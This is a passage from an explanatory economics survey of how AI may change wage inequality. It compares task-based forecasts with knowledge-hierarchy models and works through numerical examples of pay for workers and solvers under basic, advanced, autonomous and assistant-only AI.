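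In this model, lower entry barriers alone reduce the 90-10 ratio between occupations by about 9 percent, and productivity gains alone raise it by about 22 percent. Together, they raise it by about 9 percent.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also built a version that follows the adjustment over time. It leaves out productivity gains and assumes that AI shortens the retraining people need to change occupations. In this version, half of the long-run fall in inequality happens within five years and 80 percent within nine. By the end of the adjustment, the number of lawyers, judges and related workers has grown by 136 percent and their pay has fallen by about 17 percent.

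The figure for lawyers looks too large. In the model, the cost of entering a profession is proportional to retraining time, so faster retraining also lowers the licensing barrier. But AI tutoring doesn't change who may appear in court. Courts and legislatures set those rules, and if they leave them alone, lawyers' pay will hold up better than this version predicts.

### Lower wage inequality, higher wealth inequality

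The forecasts so far cover only wages. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), by Emma Rockall, Marina Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), combines a task-based model with household data to study wealth. Unlike earlier automation, AI can displace the tasks of high earners, which lowers wage inequality. But high earners may also be the people whose work AI complements best, and they own more of the capital whose returns AI raises. When firms in the model can choose how much AI to use, they adopt more of it because automating high-wage tasks saves the most money, and the rise in wealth inequality is then especially large.

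Suppose a partner earns $300,000 from work and another $100,000 from $2 million of shares, while an associate earns $100,000 and owns no shares. AI cuts the partner's pay to $270,000 and raises the return on shares from 5 to 7 percent. The ratio of their wages falls from 3 to 2.7, but the ratio of their total incomes rises from 4 to 4.1, so a forecaster who looked only at wages would wrongly conclude that their incomes had become more equal.

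### Why the forecasts have different signs

| Forecast | What AI does in the model | Change in the 90-10 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Reichardt, moderate scenario | Automates and augments tasks | Slight rise |
| Althoff and Reichardt, moderate scenario | Automates, augments and simplifies tasks | −24% |
| Althoff and Reichardt, moderate scenario | The same, with adoption costs | −15% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger, between occupations | Raises productivity | +22% |
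| Hosseini and Lichtinger, between occupations | Lowers entry barriers | −9% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger, between occupations | Does both | +9% |

Both teams find that AI narrows wage gaps when it makes work easier for less expert people. They differ on how much productivity gains widen those gaps. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate larger time savings in more expert occupations, while Althoff and Reichardt forecast similar gains across the wage distribution.

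They also choose very different values for the elasticity of substitution between occupations, which measures how readily buyers switch to an occupation's services when those services get cheaper. If it is low, a productivity gain for lawyers mostly lowers the price of legal work, but if it is high, lawyers sell much more work and keep most of the gain. Althoff and Reichardt set the elasticity at 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates. Hosseini and Lichtinger set it at 5.

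Hosseini and Lichtinger derive a simplified formula that shows how much this matters. It gives the change in the slope of pay with respect to expertise. This slope is the percentage by which pay rises when an occupation requires 1 percent more training, and they estimate that it is 0.31 today.

change in slope = [(σ − 1) × 0.036 − 0.133] / σ

Here σ is the elasticity, 0.036 is the rate at which productivity gains rise with expertise, and 0.133 is the rate at which proportional growth in the number of qualified people rises with expertise. With σ at 5, the slope barely changes, rising by 0.002. With σ at 1.57, it falls by 0.07, almost a quarter of its present size. The change in the slope switches from negative to positive at a σ of about 4.7.

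Hosseini and Lichtinger's full model gives productivity more weight than this formula does, so its turning point is probably lower. But the two published estimates, 1.34 and 1.81, are far below 5, which makes the model's forecast of a net rise in inequality look fragile.

They also left automation out of their main results because its effect depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as the full cost of running AI in a firm. When they tried different values for these quantities, automation alone changed the variance of log wages, a common measure of spread, from 0.20 to 0.13 in one case and to 0.21 in another.

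### Nobody observes the skills people don't use

Predicting where displaced accountants will go and what they will earn requires estimating how good they would be at jobs they have never done. Althoff and Reichardt infer this from test scores and task requirements, while Freund and Mann infer it from careers. If someone has worked as a software engineer, who codes, and as an economist, who codes and writes, their wage as a software engineer reveals their coding skill, and their wage as an economist then reveals their writing skill. If they have only been an economist, the model implies that their coding wasn't good enough to make software engineering the better choice.

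The best argument for both methods is that they reproduce how people move between occupations. In Freund and Mann's model, as in real careers, people who switch occupations tend to choose jobs with similar tasks. Althoff and Reichardt compared the moves in their model with real ones and found a correlation of 0.56 across 22 broad groups of occupations, but only 0.20 across the model's 93 narrower occupations. Their model therefore predicts the field that displaced people end up in moderately well, but predicts the particular job poorly.

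Errors of this kind would show up first in the pay of people who change jobs, and could also show up at the top of a profession. Five scores, mostly from a test taken in youth, can't capture how well a partner negotiates, so the model may understate how much senior people differ. The 90-10 ratio could then fall as forecast while the top-to-bottom ratio rose.

### The scores may not measure the right thing

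Many forecasts start from exposure scores, which usually count the tasks that AI could do or speed up. These scores don't separate automation from simplification, or easy tasks from hard ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare postsecondary teaching assistants with aerospace engineers. AI could automate about 30 percent of the tasks in each occupation. But the teaching assistants' automatable tasks include fairly expert ones such as grading, while the engineers' are mostly documentation and record keeping. The share of the workforce that could do the job rises by nearly 30 percentage points for teaching assistants and hardly at all for engineers. Across all occupations, exposure explains only 7 percent of the variation in this change.

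Scoring automation and simplification separately, as both teams did, helps address this problem, but language models assigned the scores, and there are signs that these scores don't distinguish well between kinds of work. Althoff and Reichardt compared their estimates of time savings with 20 experiments. The measured effects ranged from a 65 percent gain to a 19 percent slowdown, but the language model's estimate was 30 percent in 17 of the 20 cases. The estimates were fairly close on average, at about 29 percent compared with 24 percent in the experiments.

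The simplification scores matter more, because they determine the sign of Althoff and Reichardt's forecast. In the moderate scenario, the lowest score for any task is zero, so the language model's scores imply that AI would make no task harder overall. That is hard to believe, because an associate who checks an AI-drafted contract may have to notice a missing clause, which can take more skill than filling in the firm's template.

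There is decent evidence for the scores, though. For economists' tasks, the language models' ratings of the skill needed with AI correlated at 0.61 and 0.64 with two human experts' ratings, about as closely as the experts' ratings correlated with each other (0.63). Job postings also support the scores. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, postings for the occupations with the highest simplification scores began to use fewer specialist words, and by early 2026 the drop had reached 0.4 standard deviations, though part of it may come from employers using AI to write the postings. If the scores overstate how much AI simplifies tasks, junior pay will lag behind the forecast and employers will start to ask for more experience.

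### Tasks depend on each other

These models score AI on each task separately and add up the results. Mert Demirer and co-authors instead treat work as a chain of steps. AI can do several consecutive steps, with a person checking only the last one.

Suppose a contract review has five steps that each take a lawyer 30 minutes, or 150 minutes in total. AI's steps take no time, but the lawyer needs 15 minutes to check each unbroken run of them. The review takes 75 minutes if AI can do steps 1, 2 and 3, but 105 minutes if it can do steps 1, 3 and 5, although the exposure score is 60 percent in both cases. If AI then learns step 2, the time falls from 105 to 60 minutes, a saving of 45 minutes, whereas the first step AI learned saved only 15.

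A forecast that adds up separate tasks would therefore tend to be too high while AI's abilities are scattered and too low once the gaps close. Several years of disappointing productivity figures followed by a sudden change in pay would be a sign of this error.

Some tasks also have to stay with one person. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, 2026) examines how AI changes which tasks make up a job. If a firm can cheaply separate a job's tasks, it can give some to AI and leave the worker a narrower job. If the tasks belong together, for instance because a client wants one lawyer to answer for the whole case, the worker keeps the full job and AI makes them better at it.

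Task-based models can answer part of this objection. In the models of Althoff and Reichardt and of Freund and Mann, each worker does a bundle of tasks, and Freund and Mann found that a single task takes up more than half of working time in only 2 percent of occupations. But these models keep the same list of occupations before and after AI. If firms split the associate's job into a document reviewer and a junior adviser, no forecast of "associate pay" can be right, and the first evidence of the split will be new job titles.

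### Colleagues are missing

These models leave out help between colleagues. Althoff and Reichardt say that they hold the organization of work fixed, and workers in their model learn only from the tasks they do, not from seniors who explain mistakes. Yet a junior's past wage partly reflects help from seniors, so a skill estimate based on that wage counts some of the seniors' contribution as the junior's own skill.

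A modeler could add answering questions to the senior's job description and score it like any other task. Some economists have also built models of firms that contain the task model. Adding the task works as long as the amount of help stays the same, but it fails if AI changes how often juniors ask. A partner whose associates take their questions to an AI system has more hours for clients, even if AI can't do any of the partner's own work. A task-based forecast would include no direct reason for that partner's pay to change. The error would show up as rising senior pay and changing team sizes in firms where the seniors' own tasks have low exposure.

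## How a knowledge hierarchy sets pay before AI

Hierarchy models center on help between colleagues. The simplest version has two layers, workers and solvers. Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg used it in *Offshoring in a Knowledge Economy* (2006) to study teams that span two countries, and Ide and Talamàs use it to describe the economy before AI.

Each worker has one unit of time, say a year, and spends it on one project. Each project contains a problem whose difficulty, x, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Nobody knows x in advance. A person with knowledge z solves the problem if z exceeds x, and the project then earns 1. Otherwise, it earns nothing. Someone who works alone therefore earns z on average.

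A worker who gets stuck can also ask a solver. Each request takes up h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A worker with knowledge z gets stuck on a share 1 − z of problems and so uses h(1 − z) of a solver's time, which means that one solver can support

n(z) = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If h is 1/2 and the workers can solve half of all problems, each of them uses a quarter of the solver's time, and the solver supports four.

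A worker who can ask a solver with knowledge s for help completes every project whose difficulty is below s. Her own knowledge affects how often she asks for help, but not how much she produces. Four workers with knowledge 0.5 and a solver with knowledge 0.9 produce 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 together, while the same five people would produce 2.9 working alone.

Economists call this management by exception. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job that way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, argues that ranks in such organizations, such as analyst, manager and partner in a professional firm or resident and attending physician in a hospital, reflect knowledge rather than power.

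### Who works with whom

The most knowledgeable people become solvers because a solver's knowledge applies to several projects at once, whereas a worker's applies only to her own.

Better solvers also end up with better workers. Better workers ask fewer questions, so a solver can support more of them, and a larger team gains more from a better solver. Suppose one solver knows 0.8 and another knows 1, and each can support either two workers who know nothing or four workers with knowledge 0.5. If the better solver takes the better workers, the two teams together produce 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.6. If the solvers swap teams, total output falls to 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 1 = 5.2. Firms that match better solvers with better workers can therefore outbid firms that don't.

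### Solving for pay

Ide and Talamàs use an economy in which knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and h is 1/2 for their diagrams. Their formulas give each person's pay in this economy after some school algebra and one easy integral.

1. **Match workers to solvers.** Let a be the knowledge of the person on the border between the two roles, so that people below a are workers and people above a are solvers. (With knowledge spread evenly, some people in the middle would work alone if h were above 3/4.) Write m(z) for the knowledge of the solver who supports workers with knowledge z. The solvers between a and m(z) must have exactly as much time as the workers between 0 and z need. That need is the sum of h(1 − u) over all workers u from 0 to z, or (z − z²/2)/2. Since knowledge is spread evenly, the number of solvers between a and m(z) is simply m(z) − a. Therefore m(z) = a + (z − z²/2)/2.
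2. **Find the border.** The best worker, at a, works with the best solver, at 1. Setting m(a) = 1 gives a + a/2 − a²/4 = 1, or a² − 6a + 4 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is a = 3 − √5 = 0.764.
3. **Find solvers' pay.** A firm with n(z) workers that hires a slightly better solver gains the extra knowledge n(z) times over. Competition between firms passes that gain to the solver, so at this point solvers' pay rises by n(z) for each unit of knowledge. Now move from workers with knowledge z to workers who know slightly more, by an amount d. Their solver knows h(1 − z)d more, and each unit of that knowledge is worth 1/(h(1 − z)). The two terms cancel, and the solver's pay rises by exactly d. So the solver who supports workers with knowledge z earns C + z, where C is the pay of the lowest-paid solver.
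4. **Find workers' pay.** Firms compete until they make no profit, so a worker receives what she produces minus the cost of the solver time she uses: w(z) = m(z) − (1 − z)(C + z)/2.
5. **Find C.** The person on the border must earn the same in either role, or everyone near her would crowd into the better-paid one. As a worker she earns 1 − 0.118 × (C + 0.764), because (1 − 0.764)/2 is 0.118. As a solver she earns C. Setting the two equal gives C = 0.910/1.118 = 0.814.

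The formulas then give everyone's pay.

| Knowledge | Role | Team | Pay | Pay if working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worker | Asks a solver with 0.764 | 0.357 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Worker | Asks a solver with 0.811 | 0.400 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | Worker | Asks a solver with 0.951 | 0.623 | 0.5 |
| 0.764 | Either | On the border | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| 0.9 | Solver | Supports 3.0 workers with 0.325 | 1.139 | 0.9 |
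| 1 | Solver | Supports 8.5 workers with 0.764 | 1.578 | 1 |

The top-to-bottom pay ratio is 1.578/0.357, or 4.4. Since pay always rises with knowledge, the person at the 10th percentile of pay has knowledge 0.1 and the person at the 90th has 0.9, so the 90-10 ratio is 1.139/0.400, or 2.85. The ratio among American management consultants is close to this, at 2.8, but only by coincidence, because the example uses no data on consultants.

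Each extra bit of knowledge adds more to pay the more a person already knows. If a worker's knowledge rises by 0.01, she saves 0.005 of her solver's time, and her pay rises by 0.005 times the solver's pay. That increase is about 0.004 for the least knowledgeable worker and 0.008 for the most knowledgeable. For a solver, the same extra 0.01 of knowledge adds 0.02 to pay at the border between workers and solvers, where each solver supports two workers, and 0.085 at the top. The most knowledgeable solver knows 11 percent more than a solver with knowledge of 0.9 and earns 39 percent more.

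Everyone in the table earns more than they would alone, and the people near the border gain least. Total output is 38 percent higher than if nobody could ask for help. Inequality rises or falls depending on the measure. The difference between the highest and lowest pay grows from 1 to 1.22, but the 90-10 ratio falls from 9 to 2.85, because people with little knowledge earn almost nothing on their own. Firms widen pay gaps in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's 2006 model, where low-skilled workers also learn relatively less once they belong to a firm. The example above leaves out this effect because it holds knowledge fixed.

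### Why advice comes from inside a firm

So far the example assumes that everyone can see how much everyone else knows. A worker could then just as well buy advice by the hour from a self-employed expert, and the firm would hardly matter. *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge* (Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo, 2015) instead models a setting in which it is hard to judge how difficult a question is or how much an expert knows. An open market for advice then works badly because it can't keep out self-employed people with middling knowledge who pass themselves off as experts.

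Fuchs and colleagues derive a solution much like a firm, in which the experts keep all the output and pay everyone else through incentive contracts. An expert who exaggerates her knowledge therefore loses her own money when the projects fail. Fuchs and colleagues see the same pattern in professional service firms and in contracts between venture capitalists and entrepreneurs.

In the worked example, the best solver's 8.5 workers each produce 1 and earn 0.814, which leaves the solver with 1.578. A forecaster can therefore read solvers' pay in the model as a partner's profit.

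### Layers in French firms

*The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) is the most thorough check on whether firms look like this. It uses mandatory reports from French manufacturing firms for 2002 to 2007, covering about 72,000 to 78,000 firms a year and 90 percent of the sector's value added. It sorts employees by official occupation code into four layers: owners and chief executives on the payroll, senior staff, supervisors, and a bottom layer of clerks and blue-collar workers.

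Pay rises with each layer. The median hourly cost of an employee, in 2005 euros, was about 16 in the bottom layer, 23 for supervisors, 38 for senior staff and 58 at the top. The size of the layers is less regular. In 86 percent of firms with two layers, employees in the lower layer worked at least as many hours in total as those in the upper one. Only 57 percent of firms with all four layers had at least as many hours of work in each layer as in the one above it.

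About half of the variation in pay within a firm was between layers. In the two-layer model all of it would be, because everyone who works for the same solver has the same knowledge and the same pay. The model therefore doesn't explain the other half, such as why two associates at the same firm earn different salaries.

Many theories predict that bosses earn more than their staff, so finding that they do is weak evidence for this one. A better test is how pay changes when firms grow. In the version of the theory that Caliendo and colleagues test, a firm that grows a lot adds a layer at the top to deal with rare problems. The people below can then know less, and their average pay falls. A firm that grows only a little keeps the same layers and needs everyone to know more, so average pay rises in every layer. The French data fit both predictions, for firms with any number of layers, and the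 pattern reversed when firms shrank.

The falls in average pay came from changes in who worked in each layer, not from cuts to anyone's wage. Firms that added a layer tended to hire less experienced people. A forecaster who sees associates' average pay drop at a growing law firm should therefore check whether the firm is hiring more beginners.

These patterns come from factories, and Caliendo and colleagues did not try to identify what causes firms to reorganize. They also had to use pay as their main measure of knowledge, which makes it difficult to test whether knowledge determines pay. Their separate estimates for schooling and experience point the same way but rest on weaker data. For law, Garicano and Hubbard did find that American law offices in larger markets have more associates per partner.

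### What earlier technology did

Office technology has changed hierarchies before. The model gives a reason to separate tools that make it easier to ask someone else, such as email, phones and company networks, from tools that make it easier to know the answer yourself, such as databases and design software.

When each question takes less time to answer, h is lower. Halving h from 1/2 to 1/4 in the worked example and repeating the five steps raises the border to 5 − √17, or about 0.877, and C to 0.944.

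| Knowledge | Pay when h is 1/2 | Pay when h is 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | 0.641 |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.666 |
| 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.790 |
| 0.9 | 1.139 | 1.041 |
| 1 | 1.578 | 1.821 |

The top-to-bottom pay ratio falls from 4.4 to 2.8, and the 90-10 ratio falls from 2.85 to 1.56. Workers earn more because help is now plentiful. The best solver also earns more and supports 32 workers instead of 8.5. But the person at 0.9 earns 9 percent less, even though the technology lets her answer questions twice as fast. She supports 4.4 workers instead of 3.0, but they know less and still cost more to hire, so she nets only 0.235 per worker instead of 0.384. She is also now one of the weakest solvers, because the economy needs half as many.

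In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's 2004 example, pay gaps among workers also narrowed when help took less time, but the spread of pay among solvers widened fourfold. In the example here, the ratio of the highest to the lowest solver's pay stays at about 1.9. A forecast that top solvers' pay will pull far ahead therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the spread of problems and knowledge. The prediction that pay gaps among workers will narrow looks safer because it holds in both examples.

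The two-layer model takes people's knowledge as given, so it can't show what happens when learning becomes easier. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's 2006 model can, and it predicts that easier access to knowledge and easier communication affect wage inequality in opposite directions. This is probably because easier communication leads workers to rely on the same few experts, so differences in their own knowledge matter less, while easier learning lets them handle more problems on their own, which makes those differences matter more.

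*The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the contrast with two jobs. Ambassadors used to decide matters of war and peace because they couldn't ask their government in time, but they lost most of those decisions when communication became faster. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because the knowledge is easy to look up.

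In a knowledge-hierarchy model, a firm compares the cost of teaching a worker to handle a problem with the cost of having a manager answer it. When learning gets cheaper, workers solve more problems themselves, so each manager can supervise more of them. When communication gets cheaper, each answer takes less of the manager's time but workers ask more often, so the span of control (the number of workers per manager) can rise or fall. Suppose each worker faces one problem per unit of time. If workers ask for help with 20 percent of problems and each answer takes half a unit of the manager's time, the manager can support ten workers. If answers take 0.3 units but workers ask for help with 40 percent of problems, the number falls to about eight.

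To test this, Bloom and colleagues combined a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers with separate records of the software their firms used, for about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked how much managers could invest without permission from headquarters; who decided on hiring, new products and marketing; how much control production workers had over their pace and tasks; and how many people reported to the plant manager.

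- Firms with enterprise resource planning software, which puts a company's data on orders, stocks and staff into one system, gave plant managers more autonomy.
- Firms with computer-aided design and manufacturing software gave production workers more autonomy, and their plant managers had wider spans of control.
- Firms with internal data networks gave plant managers less autonomy. The estimate for production workers was also negative, but too imprecise to count as evidence.

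The opposite effects of software and networks are useful evidence because the main rival explanations don't predict them. If these technologies mattered mainly because they help units coordinate, networks should also have given local managers more autonomy. If software mattered mainly because it automates routine work, production workers should have ended up making fewer decisions.

The effects are small, though. A 20-percentage-point increase in the share of firms with planning software was associated with an increase of 0.038 standard deviations in plant managers' autonomy. A 60 percent increase in design and manufacturing software was associated with spans of control only 0.4 percent wider. Bloom and colleagues call the effect of planning software substantial because it matches what they would expect from a 38 percent increase in the share of college graduates, but the match may only mean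 that education is weakly linked to autonomy.

Firms that already trust their managers might also be more likely to buy planning software. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader, SAP, has its headquarters. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have the software, for reasons that probably have little to do with how they treat their managers. The estimates had the same sign as the simple correlations but were about ten times as large and only marginally significant. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size, and a forecaster applying these results to AI should use only the direction.

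## What happens to pay when AI joins the hierarchy

Suppose everyone in the previous section's economy gets access to an AI system that can attempt projects and answer questions. The pay gaps could nearly double or almost disappear, depending on how much the AI knows and whether it can take on projects itself. Ide and Talamàs (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) worked out when each outcome occurs. The numbers below come from applying their formulas to this economy, where knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the helping cost h is 1/2.

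### One AI, many copies

In the model, firms rent computing power to run AI agents, which are copies of a single AI. Each agent uses one unit of computing power, has knowledge zAI, and can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do. A law firm with an AI as good as its best associate can run a thousand copies of it at once. Ide and Talamàs argue that this makes AI a different kind of shock from immigration or offshoring, which add either a few similar people or many dissimilar ones.

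The assumption that the whole economy uses a single AI follows from computing power being general-purpose. Firms can use it to run the best AI available, so a weaker AI stays in use only if it needs much less computing power.

The model also assumes that computing power is plentiful, so there are more agents than people have time to work with, and some agents have to work alone. In the examples below, this takes a little over two agents per person. Projects are assumed to be even more plentiful, so nobody is unemployed. This second assumption matters a lot for a pay forecast, because Ide and Talamàs find that everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job in an extension where computing power outstrips the supply of projects. Anyone applying the basic version to lawyers is therefore assuming that clients will keep ordering more legal work.

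Ide and Talamàs call an AI basic if its knowledge matches that of people who were workers before AI, and advanced if it matches that of people who were solvers. The border between the two depends on the helping cost, h, and on how much people know, so the same AI can be basic in one place and advanced in another. In the example, h is 1/2 and the border is 0.764, so an AI with knowledge of 0.85 is advanced. If h is 1/4, the border rises to 0.877 and the same AI is basic. Ide and Talamàs expect that an AI could be basic in a rich economy and advanced in a developing one.

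### What an agent costs and what people earn beside it

Start with autonomous AI, which can be a worker, a solver or an independent producer. An agent that works alone earns zAI on average, and competition makes firms pay exactly that to rent it. All agents are identical and some of them always work alone, which fixes the price for the rest:

rental price of an agent = zAI

The pay of anyone who works directly with an agent follows from this price.

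- **People whom the AI helps.** A worker with knowledge z completes every project that the AI could solve, so she produces zAI. She uses h(1 − z) of an agent's time, at a price of zAI. Her pay is zAI × [1 − h(1 − z)].
- **People who help the AI.** A solver with knowledge z can support 1 / [h(1 − zAI)] agents. With her help, each agent produces z and costs zAI. Her pay is (z − zAI) / [h(1 − zAI)].

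In the second formula, the (1 − zAI) terms cancel when z is 1, so the most knowledgeable person earns 1/h, or 2, regardless of the AI's level of knowledge. A more knowledgeable AI leaves fewer problems for her to solve, so she can supervise more agents, but each agent costs more to rent and she earns a smaller margin on it.

People who work only with other people still earn what the five steps in the previous section give them, except that the lowest-paid solver now earns only what she would make alone. Before autonomous AI, the lowest-paid solver earned 0.814, more than the 0.764 she would have made alone. The change happens because some agents, and sometimes some people, now work alone in the middle of the knowledge scale, and pay can't jump between neighbors.

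The formulas sort everyone into roles. Because knowledge is spread evenly, the width of each range is also the share of people in it.

| Role | No AI | Autonomous AI, zAI = 0.425 | Autonomous AI, zAI = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who asks the AI | none | none | 0 to 0.345 |
| Worker who asks a person | 0 to 0.764 | 0 to 0.425 | 0.345 to 0.85 |
| Works alone | none | 0.425 to 0.533 | none |
| Solver for people | 0.764 to 1 | 0.533 to 0.700 | 0.85 to 0.952 |
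| Solver for AI | none | 0.700 to 1 | 0.952 to 1 |

### Basic AI: more solvers and worse help

An AI with knowledge of 0.425 can do routine work but isn't good enough to advise many people. By Ide and Talamàs's third proposition, some of the best workers become solvers when AI is basic, because it makes routine work cheap and so raises the demand for solvers to support that work. In the example, the share of people who are solvers rises from 24 to 47 percent.

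When someone with knowledge of 0.55 moves up from worker to solver, her pay falls from 0.656 to 0.567. A forecaster who assumed that moving from junior to senior work raises pay would get the direction of the change wrong.

In the fourth proposition, the best solvers leave their human teams to supervise AI and less knowledgeable people replace them, so everyone who remains a worker gets worse help than before. In this example, the least knowledgeable worker used to ask a solver with knowledge of 0.764 and now asks one with 0.533, so she completes 53 percent of her projects instead of 76 percent, even though she never uses AI herself. Only 30 percent of people in the example work with AI directly, but it changes almost everyone's pay.

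Ide and Talamàs split the change in a worker's pay into two effects. The match effect comes from the change in her solver, which determines how much she produces. The share effect comes from the change in the share of that output she keeps.

| Least knowledgeable worker | Output per project | Share she keeps | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.764 | 47% | 0.357 |
| Autonomous AI, zAI = 0.425 | 0.533 | 50% | 0.267 |
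| Autonomous AI, zAI = 0.85 | 0.850 | 50% | 0.425 |

With basic AI, the match effect is negative because she gets worse advice. The share effect is positive because her solver no longer earns a premium over working alone, so she keeps more of each project. The loss is larger than the gain, and her pay drops by a quarter.

The same two effects apply to the most knowledgeable person, but her pay rises. Before AI, she supported 8.5 people, each with knowledge of 0.764, and kept 19 percent of what they produced. With AI, she supports 3.5 agents, each with knowledge of 0.425. Her team produces less than half as much, but she keeps 57.5 percent of it, so her pay rises from 1.578 to 2. The workers were expensive because each could have been a solver instead, whereas an agent costs only what it would produce alone.

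Less knowledgeable solvers gain for a different reason. Solvers who used to support workers with less knowledge than the AI now have larger teams. In the example, these are all the pre-AI solvers with knowledge below about 0.93. The solver with knowledge of 0.764 supported two people before AI and now supports 3.5 agents, and her pay rises from 0.814 to 1.179.

### Advanced AI: cheap expertise at the bottom

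With knowledge of 0.85, the AI knows more than some people who were solvers before it arrived. Firms use AI agents to answer questions from the least knowledgeable third of people, so demand for human solvers shrinks. The occupational change in the third proposition then reverses. People with knowledge between 0.764 and 0.85 move from solving to routine work, and the share of people who are solvers falls from 24 to 15 percent.

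The least knowledgeable worker gains from both effects, as the table above shows. Better help raises her output from 0.764 to 0.85, and she keeps a slightly larger share of it.

A worker in the middle, with knowledge of 0.5, faces two opposing changes. She used to ask a solver with knowledge of 0.951 and now asks one with 0.895, because the best solvers have moved to supervising AI, and this lowers her output by 0.056. But her new solver earns 1.005, while her old one earned 1.314, because AI competes with human advisers. She uses a quarter of her solver's time, so her help costs 0.077 less, and her pay rises from 0.623 to 0.644.

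By contrast, the solver with knowledge of 0.9 supports 4.2 workers instead of 3.0, but her pay falls from 1.139 to 1.026. Her larger team is in line with the fourth proposition, which says that advanced AI enlarges the team of everyone who remains a solver. Her pay falls because her new workers, who know more than her old ones did, also cost more, since they could do fairly well without her. In a firm's records, this would look like a senior lawyer whose team has grown by 40 percent and whose income has dropped by 10 percent. A forecaster who estimated senior pay from the number of juniors per senior would miss the drop.

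### Who loses

According to the fifth proposition, only people at the ends of the knowledge scale gain from autonomous AI. The most knowledgeable people always gain, and the least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough. People whose knowledge equals the AI's always lose.

A firm can rent AI with knowledge zAI at a price of zAI, so it won't pay a person with the same knowledge more than that. Before AI, she earned more because working in a team made her worth more than what she could produce alone. In the example, her pay falls from 0.575 to 0.425 if the AI's knowledge is 0.425, and from 1.004 to 0.85 if it is 0.85.

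Who loses pay depends on the AI's knowledge level. If that level is 0.425, everyone below about 0.61 loses. If it is 0.85, people between about 0.63 and 0.95 lose, so someone at 0.8 gains from the first AI and loses from the second. An experienced professional's recent gains from AI are therefore weak evidence about her future pay, because AI may not have reached her level yet.

In the example, the least knowledgeable workers gain from autonomous AI only when zAI is above about 0.71. Once the AI has arrived, a worker with no knowledge keeps half of what her project earns. She earned 0.357 before, so she gains only if whoever answers her questions has knowledge above 2 × 0.357, or 0.714. When zAI is below 2/3, a person with knowledge below 0.714 answers them. When zAI is above 2/3, the AI answers them, so its knowledge must exceed 0.714. That threshold is slightly below 0.764, the border between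 basic and advanced AI, so even a basic AI can help the least knowledgeable if it is close to being advanced.

The result that the best people gain from AI requires a helping cost below 3/4, so that solvers have fairly large teams. Above that, Ide and Talamàs found cases in which autonomous AI lowers even the best people's pay. The result also requires that the AI know less than the best person, so a forecast that top lawyers will keep gaining assumes that AI won't catch up with them. If zAI reaches 1, the best person can't add anything to what the AI knows, and she earns 1, down from 1.578 before AI and from 2 when the AI was only nearly as good as she was.

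### AI that can only advise

Suppose now that the AI has the same knowledge but can't take on projects, either because the technology isn't capable enough or because a regulator forbids it. An AI agent then produces nothing unless it has a person to advise. There are more agents than people who want advice, so some go unused and the rental price falls to zero.

Workers who ask the AI then produce zAI and pay nothing for the help, so they all earn zAI regardless of their own knowledge. This is the most equalizing mechanism in the model. It is absent when AI is autonomous, because the AI's price then reflects what it could earn by working alone.

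The sixth proposition starts from this price. Nobody uses the AI unless its knowledge exceeds what the least knowledgeable worker earns without it, which is 0.357 here. If the AI's knowledge is 0.425, slightly above that threshold, only the bottom tenth of people use it. They all earn 0.425, and other people's pay changes by a few percent. If the AI's knowledge is 0.85, the bottom 73 percent use it and all earn 0.85. Only the top 2 percent are then human solvers, and the best of them earns 1.239, down from 1.578.

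Ide and Talamàs also prove four comparisons that hold for any spread of knowledge, provided the helping cost is below the limit described above:

- Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with assistant-only AI.
- Assistant-only AI makes some people worse off, as long as firms use it.
- The least knowledgeable people do at least as well with assistant-only AI as with autonomous AI or no AI.
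- The most knowledgeable people earn at least as much with autonomous AI as with assistant-only AI.

Assistant-only AI may raise or lower the pay of the most knowledgeable people compared with having no AI. In both examples here it lowers their pay, by 1 percent when the AI's knowledge is 0.425 and by 21 percent when it is 0.85.

In this version, people who know only slightly less than the AI don't use it, even though it is free. This is because firms have at most two layers, so a worker can pass on each problem only once. A worker with knowledge of 0.8 gets stuck on the hardest fifth of problems. An AI with 0.85 solves only a quarter of those, while a human solver with 0.99 solves nearly all of them, so the worker is better off paying for the human.

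Real associates can ask the AI first and a partner afterwards, a case Ide and Talamàs also consider. If asking takes the worker no time, everyone who knows less than the AI consults it, which in effect raises their knowledge towards zAI. An advanced assistant could then help the best solvers, because each worker would need them less often and they could support more workers. The ranking stays the same, since the best people still prefer an AI that can also do routine work for them. But the 21 percent fall in top pay probably overstates the effect that an assistant everyone consults first would have on partners' pay.

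### Five cases compared

The table puts the cases side by side. Average pay is also total labor income per person.

| Case | Pay at z = 0 | Pay at z = 0.5 | Pay at z = 1 | Average pay | Top-to-bottom ratio | 90-10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.357 | 0.623 | 1.578 | 0.692 | 4.4 | 2.85 |
| Assistant-only, zAI = 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.635 | 1.556 | 0.696 | 3.7 | 2.56 |
| Autonomous, zAI = 0.425 | 0.267 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.760 | 7.5 | 5.59 |
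| Assistant-only, zAI = 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 1.239 | 0.871 | 1.5 | 1.11 |
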